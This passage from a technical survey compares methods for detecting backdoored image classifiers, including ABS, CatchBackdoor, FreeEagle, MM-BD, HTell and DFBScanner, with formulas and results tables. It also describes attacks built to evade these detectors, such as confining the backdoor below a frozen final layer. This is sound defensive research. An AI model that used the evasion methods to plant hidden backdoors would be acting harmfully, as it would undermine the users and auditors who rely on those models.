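
$$\text{lift}(n,c) = \min_{x \notin c}\Big[\max_v Z_c(x;\, n=v) - Z_c(x)\Big]$$

Here *Z*_c(*x*) is the logit of class *c* for image *x*, and *Z*_c(*x*; *n* = *v*) is the same logit with neuron *n* set to *v*. The minimum runs over images of all the other classes, so the lift is small if the neuron has little effect on even one of them. The neuron's score is its largest lift minus its second largest.

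The small network invented for the previous section shows why the score is a difference. Raising the normal neuron *a*₁ by 3 adds 3 to the logits of both class 0 and class 2, so its score is 0. Raising the backdoor neuron *a*₄ by 3 adds 6 to the logit of class 2 and nothing to the others, so its score is 6.

Stimulation can give a neuron a value that no real image produces, so a high score doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. In one MNIST network, a normal neuron and a backdoor neuron responded similarly to stimulation. But the normal neuron never exceeded 1.8 on any image, which was too low to raise any class's logit, while the backdoor neuron reached 10.4 on a triggered image.

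Liu and colleagues therefore take the ten neurons with the highest scores and try to reconstruct a trigger for each:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; w_1 D - w_2\, a_n + w_3 \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Liu and colleagues search for a small patch that raises the neuron's value *a*ₙ while keeping *D*, the change in the rest of its layer, low. For filter triggers, they search for a simple image transformation instead. They then apply the result to clean images not used in the search. If the network assigns most of them to one class, that class is the suspected target. In a later version of *ABS*, written for the TrojAI competition, the search objective also rewards raising the target class's logit.

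### What ABS costs and what it found

ABS runs ten searches regardless of how many classes the network has, but it must first stimulate every neuron. The table lists running times in seconds. Both methods use one image per class.

| Network | Classes | Stimulation | Trigger searches | ABS in total | *Neural Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 1,370 |
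| ResNet110, GTSRB | 43 | 480 | 1,100 | 1,580 | 50,400 |
| VGG, faces | 2,622 | 18,000 | 300 | 18,300 | unfinished after 96 hours |

ABS saves almost no time with ten classes, but is about 32 times as fast with 43. On the face network, which has millions of neurons, stimulation takes nearly all of the five hours. Liu and colleagues achieved these times by sampling neuron values, with more samples where the logit's slope changes. In a network with ReLU activations, the graph of each logit against a neuron's value consists of straight-line segments, which they could calculate exactly. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the exact calculation took hours on a ResNet.

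The tests covered 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. In all but one group of backdoored networks, the reconstructed triggers worked on at least 90% of images on average. The exception was a traffic sign detector, at 77%. Triggers reconstructed from clean networks usually worked on far fewer images, but the highest rate was 80%, on CIFAR-10. This happened because most deer in that dataset have antlers, a natural shortcut that let a patch resembling antlers make the network classify images as deer.

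Liu and colleagues report that ABS had detection rates of 98% or more for patches and other pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. For *Neural Cleanse* they report 60% to 78% on most of the same networks when it had the whole training set, and 7% to 33% with one image per class. These figures are not directly comparable, because those for ABS are the average success rates of the reconstructed triggers, whereas those for *Neural Cleanse* are how often it flagged the right target. The triggers also covered about 6% of the image, and on one architecture *Neural Cleanse* had found every trigger that covered 4% or less.

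Trigger size also matters to ABS, because its search limits how large the reconstructed patch can be. With the limit at 6% of the image, the reconstructed triggers always worked when the real trigger covered up to 10% of the image, but they worked on only 33% of images when it covered 14%. Raising the limit to 25% fixed this, at least on CIFAR-10.

### When many neurons share the backdoor

ABS assumes that a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's logit. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran the published code on simple patch backdoors, which ABS should handle. ABS found the backdoors when the attacker had poisoned half the training images. When the attacker had poisoned 11%, the real trigger still worked more than 99% of the time, but the reconstructed trigger's success rate fell below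 the code's threshold of 88% and was close to the rate for a clean network.

They suggest that heavy poisoning changes a few neurons drastically, while lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons that have to act together. A second experiment supports this. They planted a backdoor by retraining a clean network while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value, which forces the change to spread. On a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the real trigger worked on almost all images, but the reconstructed trigger worked on only 56%, compared with 58% for the clean network.

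Liu and colleagues had also included networks with 1% and 9% poisoning, but published one combined score for all three levels, so the disagreement is hard to settle from their figures. ABS also did poorly in other tests. *DeBackdoor* (2025) attributes its poor results on the Trojan Detection Challenge networks to its assumption that only a few neurons are compromised. In *BadBone* (2026), ABS classified all six backdoored networks as clean, although some of them had no single target class.

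A defender could stimulate several neurons at once, as Liu and colleagues propose, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and two neurons may not be enough.

### CatchBackdoor: pushing a normal path towards the backdoor

A path can include several neurons in every layer without testing all their combinations. Jin, Chen and colleagues, in *CatchBackdoor*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2024, start from the path of a normal input and change it until it resembles the backdoor's path. They define the contribution of neuron *n* as the gradient

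$$\xi_n(x) = \frac{\partial L(x, y)}{\partial \varphi_n(x)}$$

where *L* is the network's loss on image *x* with correct class *y*, and φₙ(*x*) is the neuron's value. In a convolutional layer, they treat each channel as one neuron and use its average value.

Effective paths, described in the previous section, collect the neurons that support the current answer. A neuron with a large positive gradient would instead push the network away from the correct answer if its value rose, and a neuron can have such a gradient even when its value is zero. In the small network, the backdoor neuron *b*₄ is 0 on a clean image of class 0, but its contribution is 0.21, the highest in its layer. The next highest is 0.11. The gradient therefore points to the backdoor, but the defender still has to find a change to the image that switches the neuron on.

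By default, an input's path consists of the three neurons with the highest contributions in each layer and the connections between them. For the starting path, Jin and colleagues leave out the fully connected layers near the output so that different inputs give more varied paths.

They then alter the path in rounds, which they call fuzzing, after the method of testing software by feeding it altered inputs until something goes wrong. In each round, they increase the contributions of the neurons on the current path, find which neurons now contribute most, and record the new path. After about 30 rounds, they keep the neurons that appeared most often in each layer, this time including the fully connected layers.

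In a backdoored network with one target class, the paths of different inputs should all converge on the backdoor's path. Jin and colleagues call this a proposition, but they support it with experiments, not a proof.

The final path Ψ then gives a trigger *t*, which they add to the original image:

$$t = \frac{\partial \Psi(x)}{\partial x}, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{clip}(x + \mu t)$$

The strength μ is usually 0.5. A set of neurons has no derivative, so Ψ in this formula presumably stands for their combined contributions.

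The last step is to classify the altered images and see whether one class dominates. The label change rate (LCR) is the share of altered images that the network assigns to the most common class:

$$\text{LCR} = \max_c \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\hat{x}_i) = c\big]$$

If it exceeds 50%, CatchBackdoor flags the network and names that class as the target. Like BTI-DBF, the method doesn't need a separate search for each class.

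Jin and colleagues follow one example, starting from an image of a 0, in a LeNet-5 network with a backdoor to the digit 9. By the eighth round, the strongest neuron in the fifth layer has changed, but the network still classifies the image as a 0. After 30 rounds, the strongest neuron in every layer matches that of a real triggered image, and the network classifies the image as a 9.

### Do paths control the decision, and do they converge?

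Jin and colleagues tested whether a path determines the network's prediction by swapping paths between classes. For each of 500 clean images, they set the strongest neuron of the original class in each layer to zero and inserted the values of the chosen class's strongest neurons. The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed to the chosen class.

| Network | Class 1 | Class 5 | Class 9 |
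|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 96.6 | 94.2 | 86.2 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 84.4 |

With replacement neurons chosen at random, the rate was only about 10%, so one neuron per layer has a lot of influence over the answer. But the swap changes all the layers at once, so neurons close to the output may account for much of the effect. It also tests ordinary classes, so it doesn't show that a backdoor has its own path.

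The convergence test comes closer to answering that question. Jin and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor in LeNet-5 networks and compared the altered paths with the path of a real trigger. The overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in either, rose to about 0.6 after 35 rounds and stayed there. If the two paths are equally large, they share about three quarters of their neurons. The result was similar whether the search began with a digit, an image from another dataset or random noise.

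An overlap of 0.6 is substantial, but it does not by itself identify a backdoor, because the class paths of two digits in a clean LeNet can overlap as much. The clean LeNet figure counts connections, though, not neurons. The classes that the network assigns to the altered images are better evidence. Jin and colleagues found that a clean LeNet-5 spread these images fairly evenly over the classes, while two backdoored ones assigned most of them to the target.

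### Eleven attacks on seven networks

The main experiment covers 11 attacks on seven architectures, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ten animal classes from ImageNet. One attack doesn't work on MNIST's greyscale images, which leaves 74 combinations of attack and architecture. The attacker poisoned between 10% and 30% of the training images. For each network, Jin and colleagues generated 500 altered images with each method and measured the label change rate.

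This table sums up their results by the number of combinations in which each method detected the backdoor. The hidden trigger attack plants the trigger through the latent features of its poisoned images. Adversarial backdoor embedding (ABE) trains the network to give triggered and normal images similar latent features. DFST is a feature-space attack that can change every pixel.

| Method | BadNets (of 7) | Hidden trigger (of 7) | ABE (of 7) | DFST (of 4) | All attacks (of 74) |
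|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| TABOR | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| ABS | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 60 |
| K-Arm | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 67 |
| UNICORN | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 74 |
| CatchBackdoor | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 74 |

The advantage over ABS is clearest for ABE. ABS missed it on every architecture, while CatchBackdoor's rates were between 75% and 91%. Using several neurons per layer seems important. When Jin and colleagues limited the path to one neuron per layer, the label change rate for ABE was low, but it rose above 65% with three.

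Path analysis gives CatchBackdoor a smaller advantage over UNICORN, which reconstructs triggers through learned transformations. Both methods passed the threshold in all 74 combinations, with average label change rates of 80% for CatchBackdoor and 75% for UNICORN.

CatchBackdoor also worked with much lighter poisoning than the 11% at which ABS failed in tests by Qiu, Ma and colleagues. When Jin and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images in a supplementary test on VGG16, CatchBackdoor's label change rates for five attacks were still between 73% and 86%, compared with 71% to 84% for UNICORN.

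The ranking depends on a measure that Jin and colleagues chose. They applied the same 50% threshold to *Neural Cleanse* as to the other methods, instead of comparing patch sizes. This threshold suits some methods better than others. ABS can reconstruct a trigger that works on 58% or even 80% of images in a clean network, so a 50% cut-off would flag some clean networks too.

The comparison includes no clean networks, so it gives no false positive rates. A separate test ran CatchBackdoor alone on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, using only three of the attacks. The clean networks stayed below 50%, and thresholds between 40% and 60% usually separated the two groups well.

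CatchBackdoor's running time is close to that of ABS. It took 940 seconds to generate 100 altered images on VGG19, compared with 864 for ABS and 1,907 for *Neural Cleanse*.

### Large triggers and random noise

Because CatchBackdoor does not penalize patch size, it should find large triggers as well as small ones. Jin and colleagues tested this with square patches, poisoning 5% of the training images. The table shows label change rates in percent, with a dash where the method did not detect the backdoor.

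| Patch width in pixels | *Neural Cleanse*, MNIST | K-Arm, MNIST | CatchBackdoor, MNIST | *Neural Cleanse*, CIFAR-10 | K-Arm, CIFAR-10 | CatchBackdoor, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 81.6 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| 7 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 78.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| 10 | – | 68.0 | 65.2 | – | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| 13 | – | – | 60.2 | – | 66.0 | 74.2 |
| 18 | – | – | 57.8 | – | – | 72.8 |
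| 22 | – | – | 56.2 | – | – | 70.2 |

*Neural Cleanse* fails on triggers of 10 by 10 pixels or larger, while CatchBackdoor still detects a 22 by 22 patch, which covers nearly half of a CIFAR-10 image. Jin and colleagues conclude that the backdoor's path is independent of trigger size, but their results support a weaker claim. The label change rate falls steadily as the patch grows, and for the largest patch on MNIST it is only six points above the threshold.

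Large patches on MNIST could also cause false alarms. *DeBackdoor* reports that a patch of 10 by 10 pixels can rewrite a digit, so a suitable patch works almost every time even in a clean network. Jin and colleagues did not include clean networks in this test either.

A defender without images can start from random noise. The network assigns the noise to some class, and the search proceeds as it would from a real image. In 12 combinations of network and attack, the label change rate was between 60% and 90%, so CatchBackdoor detected every backdoor. The rate averaged about 74%, compared with 85% for the same combinations when the search began with real images. For ABE, the rate on LeNet-5 fell from 91% to 71%, although Jin and colleagues report no significant decrease for ABE.

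### Where CatchBackdoor struggles

For DFST, CatchBackdoor's average label change rate was only just above the threshold, at 54.8% to 61.4% on the four architectures, so a small difference between networks could put one below it. UNICORN's rates were similarly low, from 51.4% to 63.2%.

K-Arm, which searches at the pixel level, did slightly better than CatchBackdoor on some clean-label attacks. On LeNet-4, its rate for the Sleeper Agent attack was 86.8%, compared with 82.0% for CatchBackdoor. Jin and colleagues suspect that the path is only weakly connected to the target class when the poisoned images carry their correct labels, so the search may converge on the wrong path.

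CatchBackdoor also assumes one trigger and one target class. The Marksman attack lets the attacker choose any class as the target when using the trigger, and CatchBackdoor missed it on a 200-class dataset, probably because there are several backdoor paths to converge on. (UNICORN just detected it, at 56.2%.)

CatchBackdoor's reported success on all-to-all attacks is harder to interpret. Its label change rates on these attacks ranged from 62% to 89%, but a backdoor that sends each class to a different target should not send more than half of a mixed set of images to one class. Jin and colleagues write that the method finds a path for each target, which suggests that they measured the rate separately for each target, but they do not explain the calculation.

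### Attackers who know the method

Jin and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to defeat CatchBackdoor. In the first, the attacker trains the network so that neurons in the second-to-last layer contribute similarly, so the important ones are harder to pick out. In the second, the attacker makes the contributions for triggered images resemble those for normal images. Liu and colleagues had tried similar attacks on ABS, using neuron values instead of gradients. ABS still found the backdoors, but it had to reconstruct triggers for 40 neurons instead of ten.

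CatchBackdoor's label change rates under the two attacks were between 85.0% and 88.3%. These rates are surprisingly high, because 56 of the 74 rates in the main experiment, where the attacker was not trying to evade CatchBackdoor, were below 85%. Jin and colleagues say that the attacks make detection harder and credit the good results to choosing neurons by frequency, but they do not explain why the rates were higher than most of those in the main experiment.

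The experimental settings probably explain this. Both attacks used small patches, the easiest kind of trigger for CatchBackdoor. They lowered its rate by 3 to 9 points compared with ordinary BadNets patches, for which the rate was between 90.0% and 93.6%. Jin and colleagues also used five neurons per layer instead of three, a change they had found can raise the rate. The real effect of the attacks may therefore be larger than the figures suggest, and the experiment does not show how well CatchBackdoor would do if an attacker combined either attack with a harder trigger such as DFST.

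## Can the last layers alone give the target class away?

A trigger can be a patch, a warp or a colour filter, but it must raise the target class's logit above all the others. Several detectors therefore ignore the trigger and examine the layers near the output, where latent features become class scores. These layers are small compared with the rest of the network, so these detectors are fast, and many need no images.

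### What a trigger has to do to the logits

Suppose the network has a linear head, a clean image has latent features **h**, and the trigger shifts them by **δ**. The target class *t* beats every other class *j* by more than some amount Δ if

$$\underbrace{(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_j)^\top \mathbf{h} + (b_t-b_j)}_{\text{clean part}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_j)^\top \boldsymbol{\delta}}_{\text{trigger part}} \;>\; \Delta \quad \text{for every } j \ne t$$

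The clean part is the gap between the two logits without the trigger. If the correct class leads the target by 5 on the clean image, the clean part is −5, and the trigger part has to exceed 5 + Δ. Yu and colleagues base their detector, HTell, on this inequality. They group *b*ₜ − *b*ⱼ with the trigger part because training can raise *b*ₜ to help the backdoor. But a higher *b*ₜ also favours the target on clean images, which limits how far it can rise.

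Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain why poisoned training data tends to change the head. When the network trains on a triggered image labelled *t*, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η makes these changes:

$$\mathbf{w}_t \leftarrow \mathbf{w}_t + \eta\,(1-p_t)(\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\delta}), \qquad b_t \leftarrow b_t + \eta\,(1-p_t)$$

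Here *p*ₜ is the probability the network currently gives the target. In many networks the latent features are never negative, so such a step cannot lower any of the target's weights. Ordinary images of the target class have the same effect, but poisoning adds more images with that label. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a common setting in these experiments, the target has about twice as many training images as any other class. Some of the effect on the head's weights may therefore come from this imbalance rather than from the trigger.

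Training can also satisfy the inequality by changing **δ**, which depends on the backbone, while leaving the head unchanged. The backdoor is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, to leave a mark on the head.

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives some visual evidence that a backdoor enlarges the region a network assigns to the target class. The method takes three clean images, lays a plane through them in the space of all images, and colours each point by the class the network predicts there. In backdoored networks, the regions around the three images shrink and the target class covers much of the surrounding area, so the class with the largest area is the suspected target. The method needs clean images. It also maps the space of images rather than latent features, so it supports the idea behind HTell only indirectly.

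### FreeEagle: which class attracts the others?

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FREEEAGLE*, cut the network at a middle layer, such as the 8th of VGG-16, and keep only the later part *B*. For each class *c*, they use gradient descent to create artificial latent features that *B* assigns to *c*:

$$\mathbf{h}_c = \arg\min_{\mathbf{h}} \; \ell\big(c,\, B(\mathbf{h})\big) + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert_2$$

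The penalty, with λ = 0.005, keeps the features small. If the cut comes after a ReLU, the features must also be non-negative. Fu and colleagues do this twice per class and average the results.

They then pass each class's features through *B* and record the probabilities of all the other classes. In a backdoored network, the later layers have learned to rank the trigger's features above those of the source classes. Fu and colleagues expect this to raise the target class's probability slightly even when no trigger is present, perhaps to 0.01, compared with 0.00001 for another class. Artificial features show the difference more consistently than real images, whose quality varies.

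The probabilities in this invented four-class example are in thousandths. Each row shows the features made for one class, and FreeEagle sets the diagonal to zero.

| Features made for | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Class 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Class 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Class 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Column average | 1.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

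Class 2 attracts the features of all the others, so it is the suspect. To decide whether its average is high enough to report a backdoor, FreeEagle computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(v) - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

where *v* holds the column averages and *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ are their lower and upper quartiles. With the usual interpolation, *Q*₁ is 1.375 and *Q*₃ is 3.75, so the score is 5.25 / 2.375, or 2.2. With only four classes, the outlier pulls up *Q*₃ and the score can never reach 3, however large the outlier. This problem disappears with five or more classes, but Fu and colleagues still found detection easier on datasets with many classes, where there are more values to compare.

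Similar classes complicate the test. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, features made for "dog" also raise the probability of "cat", so the cat column is already high. If a weak backdoor adds a second high column, the largest value stands out less and the score falls below that of a clean network. Fu and colleagues therefore flag a network if its score is too far above or below a typical clean value, which is 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale. When a network is flagged for a low score, the highest column could belong to "cat" instead of the target class.

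The table below shows true positive rates in percent for patch triggers, at false positive rates of 5% or less. "Selected" means the trigger worked only on certain source classes.

| Dataset | FreeEagle, all sources | FreeEagle, selected | *Neural Cleanse*, all sources | *Neural Cleanse*, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99 | 89 | 100 | 21 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 99 | 74 | 75 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 71 | 90 | 7 |
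| MNIST | 97 | 78 | 83 | 23 |

The gap is largest for backdoors that act only on selected source classes, because FreeEagle records every pair of classes separately. Its score then averages each column, which dilutes a backdoor with a single source class and probably explains part of the drop. FreeEagle took 81 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 4,412 seconds for *Neural Cleanse*.

Fu and colleagues had chosen a separate threshold for each combination of dataset, architecture and trigger. When they pooled all their networks, FreeEagle's true positive rate was only 65%, but the best of the five other methods reached only 33%. In later tests by Yu and colleagues, FreeEagle's rate was about 35%.

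### MM-BD: how large can each class's margin get?

MM-BD searches for an input that makes the network as certain as possible of a given class. It measures certainty by the margin, the gap between that class's logit and the highest logit among the others:

$$M_t = \max_x \Big[ z_t(x) - \max_{k \ne t} z_k(x) \Big]$$

Wang and colleagues start the search from several random images and keep the largest margin they find for each class. They then apply the order-statistic p-value to these margins. If the largest margin is an outlier, they name its class as the target. They reason that a network overfits to a trigger that appears many times in its training data, so the target class can reach a larger margin than ordinary features would allow. The search runs through the whole network, but it uses only the logits and requires no assumptions about the trigger's form.

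In later tests with less poisoning than Wang and colleagues used, MM-BD's success depended on how many source classes the attacker chose. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, found that MM-BD identified the target of a faint chessboard trigger in every trial when all classes were sources, but in only 32% of trials when there was one source. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' report that MM-BD works for any number of source classes, which would be expected because its search uses no images from them.

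They suggest two reasons for such failures. With little poisoning, the trigger may add too little to the target's margin, and some clean classes have such distinctive features that their margins are just as large.

### Removing a class's natural features

The idea behind class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) is to stop the search from using a class's natural features. A clean class should then lose most of its margin, which comes only from those features, while the target class should keep the part of its margin that comes from the trigger.

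Yang and colleagues first show that it works in a simple linear classifier. Assume that a clean class's weights are a sum of its training examples **y**ᵢ, multiplied by non-negative numbers γᵢ, and that the target's weights also include a triggered example **q**:

$$\mathbf{w}_k = \sum_i \gamma_i \mathbf{y}_i, \qquad \mathbf{w}_t = \sum_i \gamma_i \mathbf{y}_i + \alpha\,\mathbf{q}$$

The detector finds the input of length 1 with the largest logit. CSO also requires this input to be orthogonal to all the clean examples of the class under test. A clean class's weights are built entirely from its clean examples, so its largest logit falls to zero. The target class keeps the part of α**q** that is orthogonal to its clean examples.

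For example, suppose a clean class has weights (5, 0, 0) and the target class has weights (0, 3, 2), where the 3 comes from natural features and the 2 from the trigger. Without the condition, the largest logits are 5 for the clean class and about 3.6 for the target, so the detector would flag the wrong class. With the condition, they are 0 and 2, so it would flag the target.

In a deep network the separation is less clean, so CSO uses a penalty instead of a strict condition. For each class, it learns a mask *v*ₜ that selects the latent features on which the class's correct classification depends. BTI-DBF learns its mask in the same way, but uses a single mask for all classes. The penalty on a candidate input *x* is

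$$C_t(x) = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{x' \in D_t} \max\Big(0,\; \cos\big(A(x),\; v_t \odot A(x')\big)\Big)$$

where *D*ₜ is a small set of clean images of class *t*, and *A* is the network up to its last convolutional layer. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Combined with MM-BD, the search maximises the margin minus λ*C*ₜ(*x*), with λ = 400. This makes MM-BD more sensitive, but the defender now needs clean images, usually ten per class.

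### How much does the penalty help?

Yang and colleagues made the test hard by poisoning only about as many training images as each attack needed to work, as little as 0.1% for BadNets. They trained ten networks per attack and ran each detector five times on each network. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 as percentages of trials. For backdoored networks, a result counts as correct only if it includes the right target class.

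| Networks | *Neural Cleanse* | *Neural Cleanse* with CSO | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| BadNets, all sources | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| WaNet, all sources | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| BppAttack, all sources | 0 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| BadNets, one source | 94 | 90 | 66 | 96 |
| BadNets, one source, mixed labels | 48 | 66 | 40 | 70 |
| WaNet, one source | 0 | 14 | 0 | 20 |

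CSO improved most results and reduced MM-BD's false alarms, from 14% to 4% here and from 24% to 14% on traffic signs. MM-BD with CSO still missed BppAttack and WaNet with one source in most trials. BppAttack may be hard to detect partly because its triggered images resemble the target's natural features. At the last convolutional layer, their average similarity to those features was 0.63, compared with 0.32 for BadNets, so the penalty may suppress some of the trigger too. Heavier poisoning makes detection easier, and at a 10% poisoning rate MM-BD with CSO identified BppAttack's target in 88% of trials.

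*Neural Cleanse* did surprisingly well on BadNets with one source, where it is known to be weak. In those networks, the trigger also diverted 54% of images from classes that the attacker had not chosen, so the backdoor behaved almost as if it had many sources. The mixed-label version cut this rate to 25% by adding correctly labelled images with the trigger. Both TrojAI and Fu and colleagues had done much the same before, although Yang and colleagues present the attack as new.

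CSO depends on a separate mask for each class. With one mask for all classes, the result for mixed-label BadNets fell from 70% to 36%. The penalty worked about as well with five clean images per class as with ten, but with one image per class the method wrongly flagged clean networks in 30% of trials.

### HTell: random features straight into the head

MM-BD and FreeEagle run an optimisation for every class. HTell (Yu et al.) avoids this by feeding random latent features, called probes, directly into the head. If the backdoor has enlarged the target's region of latent space, more probes should land in it.

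HTell first passes 32 images of random noise through the backbone to find the range of its latent features. If the features are never negative, as in ResNet18, each number in a probe comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If they can be negative, the numbers usually come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest value observed. The detection rate depends heavily on this choice. On ResNet18, uniform probes detected 99% of backdoored networks and normally distributed probes detected 81%. On EfficientNet, the rates were 63% for uniform probes and 97% for normally distributed ones.

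The head turns each probe **h**ₙ into class probabilities, and HTell averages them over all *N* probes:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_i(\mathbf{h}_n)$$

If the largest *r*ᵢ is above a threshold, HTell flags the network and names class *i* as the target. For PreactResNet18, it uses the square root of the sum of squared probabilities, which gives more weight to a few very confident responses. The whole test takes about 13 milliseconds. HTell detected 99% of backdoored networks in its developers' main tests.

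That result depends on calibration. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored calibration networks to set thresholds and, for each architecture, to choose the probe distribution and type of average. They set the thresholds to catch as many backdoors as possible while keeping the false positive rate below 5%. The margin for error can be small. For one group of ten-class networks, the threshold was 0.179, while a perfectly balanced head would give every class 0.1.

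A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to train such a collection first or do without a threshold. Yu and colleagues tested the second option by ranking the networks in mixed collections by their largest average response. The backdoored networks nearly always ranked highest, and the class with the largest response was usually the true target. This ranking is useful for auditing a large repository but not for checking a single network, because there is nothing to compare it with.

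### What the probes measure

HTell treats the head as a black box, but for a linear head with uniform probes, a short calculation shows what it responds to. Each of the *D* numbers in a probe has an average of ½, so the expected logit of class *i* is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i] = \mathbf{w}_i^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{h}] + b_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{ij} + b_i$$

A class's expected logit is its bias plus half the sum of its weights, or equivalently its bias plus *D*/2 times its average weight. In ResNet18, where *D* is 512, raising a class's average weight by 0.01 raises its expected logit by 2.56, which multiplies its odds against any other class by about 13.

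An earlier detector by Fields and colleagues looks for the class with the highest average weight. If the biases are equal, this ranks the classes in the same order as their expected logits, without any probes. HTell can still rank them differently because it averages probabilities instead of logits, so the spread of the logits also matters. For uniform probes, the variance of *z*ᵢ is ‖**w**ᵢ‖²/12. A class with an ordinary average weight but a long weight vector therefore has logits that vary widely between probes, and it will receive most of the probability on some of them.

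With normally distributed probes, the average weight does not affect the expected logit, which is *b*ᵢ. The variance is σ²‖**w**ᵢ‖², where σ is the standard deviation of the probes. HTell's result then depends on the bias, the length of the weight vector and its angles to the weight vectors of the other classes.

This fits the results of Yu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 networks with patch triggers. On GoogLeNet, both detectors found all 32 backdoors. On PreactResNet18, where HTell uses normal probes, the average-weight test found none and HTell found 31. The average-weight test found only one of 32 on VGG16, whose head has several layers, so the formula no longer applies and the final layer's weights alone don't determine how the head responds.

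### DFBScanner: reading only the weights

If the weights reveal the target class, a defender can examine them directly. In the companion paper to HTell, Yu and colleagues present DFBScanner, which calculates up to 62 indicators from the final layer's weights and biases. These include each class's average weight, the length of its weight vector, the angles between that vector and those of the other classes, its bias, and the sum of its weights and bias. That sum is the class's logit for a probe whose features all equal 1, so it is closely related to HTell's expected logit.

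So many indicators are used because backdoors leave different marks. In a ResNet18 with a Blend backdoor, the target class had a median weight similar to the other classes, but its bias and the upper quartile of its weights were the highest. In some other networks, the target's average weight stood out. The best single indicator identified the target class in 67% of backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, 94% on GTSRB and 89% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. In most architectures, the length of the weight vector was among the best indicators.

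DFBScanner averages the selected indicators into one score per class. It uses cosine similarity to compare this list of scores with the average list from clean networks, and flags the network if the two are too different. It identifies the highest-scoring class as the target only in a flagged network.

The method detected 97% of 4,320 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones, in about a millisecond each on an ordinary processor. (The false positive rate of 0.95% in the paper's abstract comes from a smaller test.) Performance was weaker for CIFAR-10 networks that end in several fully connected layers, at 80% for VGG16 and 66% for a small convolutional network. Yu and colleagues think the anomaly spreads over these layers, which leaves less of it in the last one.

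DFBScanner needs even more preparation than HTell. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to select the indicators and thresholds. For the most accurate version, they selected these separately for each architecture and dataset. Comparing scores with clean ones also requires clean networks for the same task, which defenders usually don't have. In a test without this preparation, they mixed three backdoored networks into each group of clean ones and looked for outliers. DFBScanner found 51 of the 54 backdoored networks and raised no false alarms, but almost all the networks in the test were clean.

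An attacker can keep the mark out of the final layer by training a clean network, freezing its last layer and then training the backdoor into the other layers. In terms of the inequality, the backbone learns to produce a shift **δ** that the frozen weights already map to the target class. Against this attack, DFBScanner detected only 12% of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and 2.5% of those trained on traffic signs. HTell has the same weakness.

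FreeEagle starts from a middle layer, which leaves the attacker fewer layers in which to hide the backdoor. Fu and colleagues tried an attack that confines the backdoor to the layers before a chosen point. When that point was FreeEagle's starting layer in a traffic-sign network, the detection rate fell to 44%, but the trigger worked only about 5% of the time.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

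A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and represents each as a vector, with one extra vector that collects information about the whole image. Every layer adds its output to these vectors, and the head takes the final value of the extra vector as its input. The outputs of early and late layers therefore lie in the same space, so a defender can compare the head's weights directly with those of much earlier layers.

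Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, first looked for the trigger's representation while assuming that they knew the trigger. At each layer *l*, they averaged the difference between the activations of triggered images *x̂* and their clean originals *x*:

$$\mathbf{r}^{\,l} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \big(\hat{x}^{\,l} - x^{\,l}\big)$$

This direction is the average of the shift called **δ** above, measured inside the network. In 33 backdoored networks, adding the direction to the vectors of clean images caused 94% of them, on average, to be classified as the target class. Removing the direction from the weights that write into the shared space reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. A single direction therefore accounts for most of the backdoor's effect, but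 this experiment cannot help a defender who doesn't have the trigger.

To name the target without it, Karayalçin and colleagues compare the head's weights **c**ᵢ for each class with the output weights *W* of the first few layers. They add up all the values in |**c**ᵢᵀ*W*| that exceed a threshold τ. A high total means that an early layer can push directly towards class *i*, which a shortcut would do. The test for an outlier is

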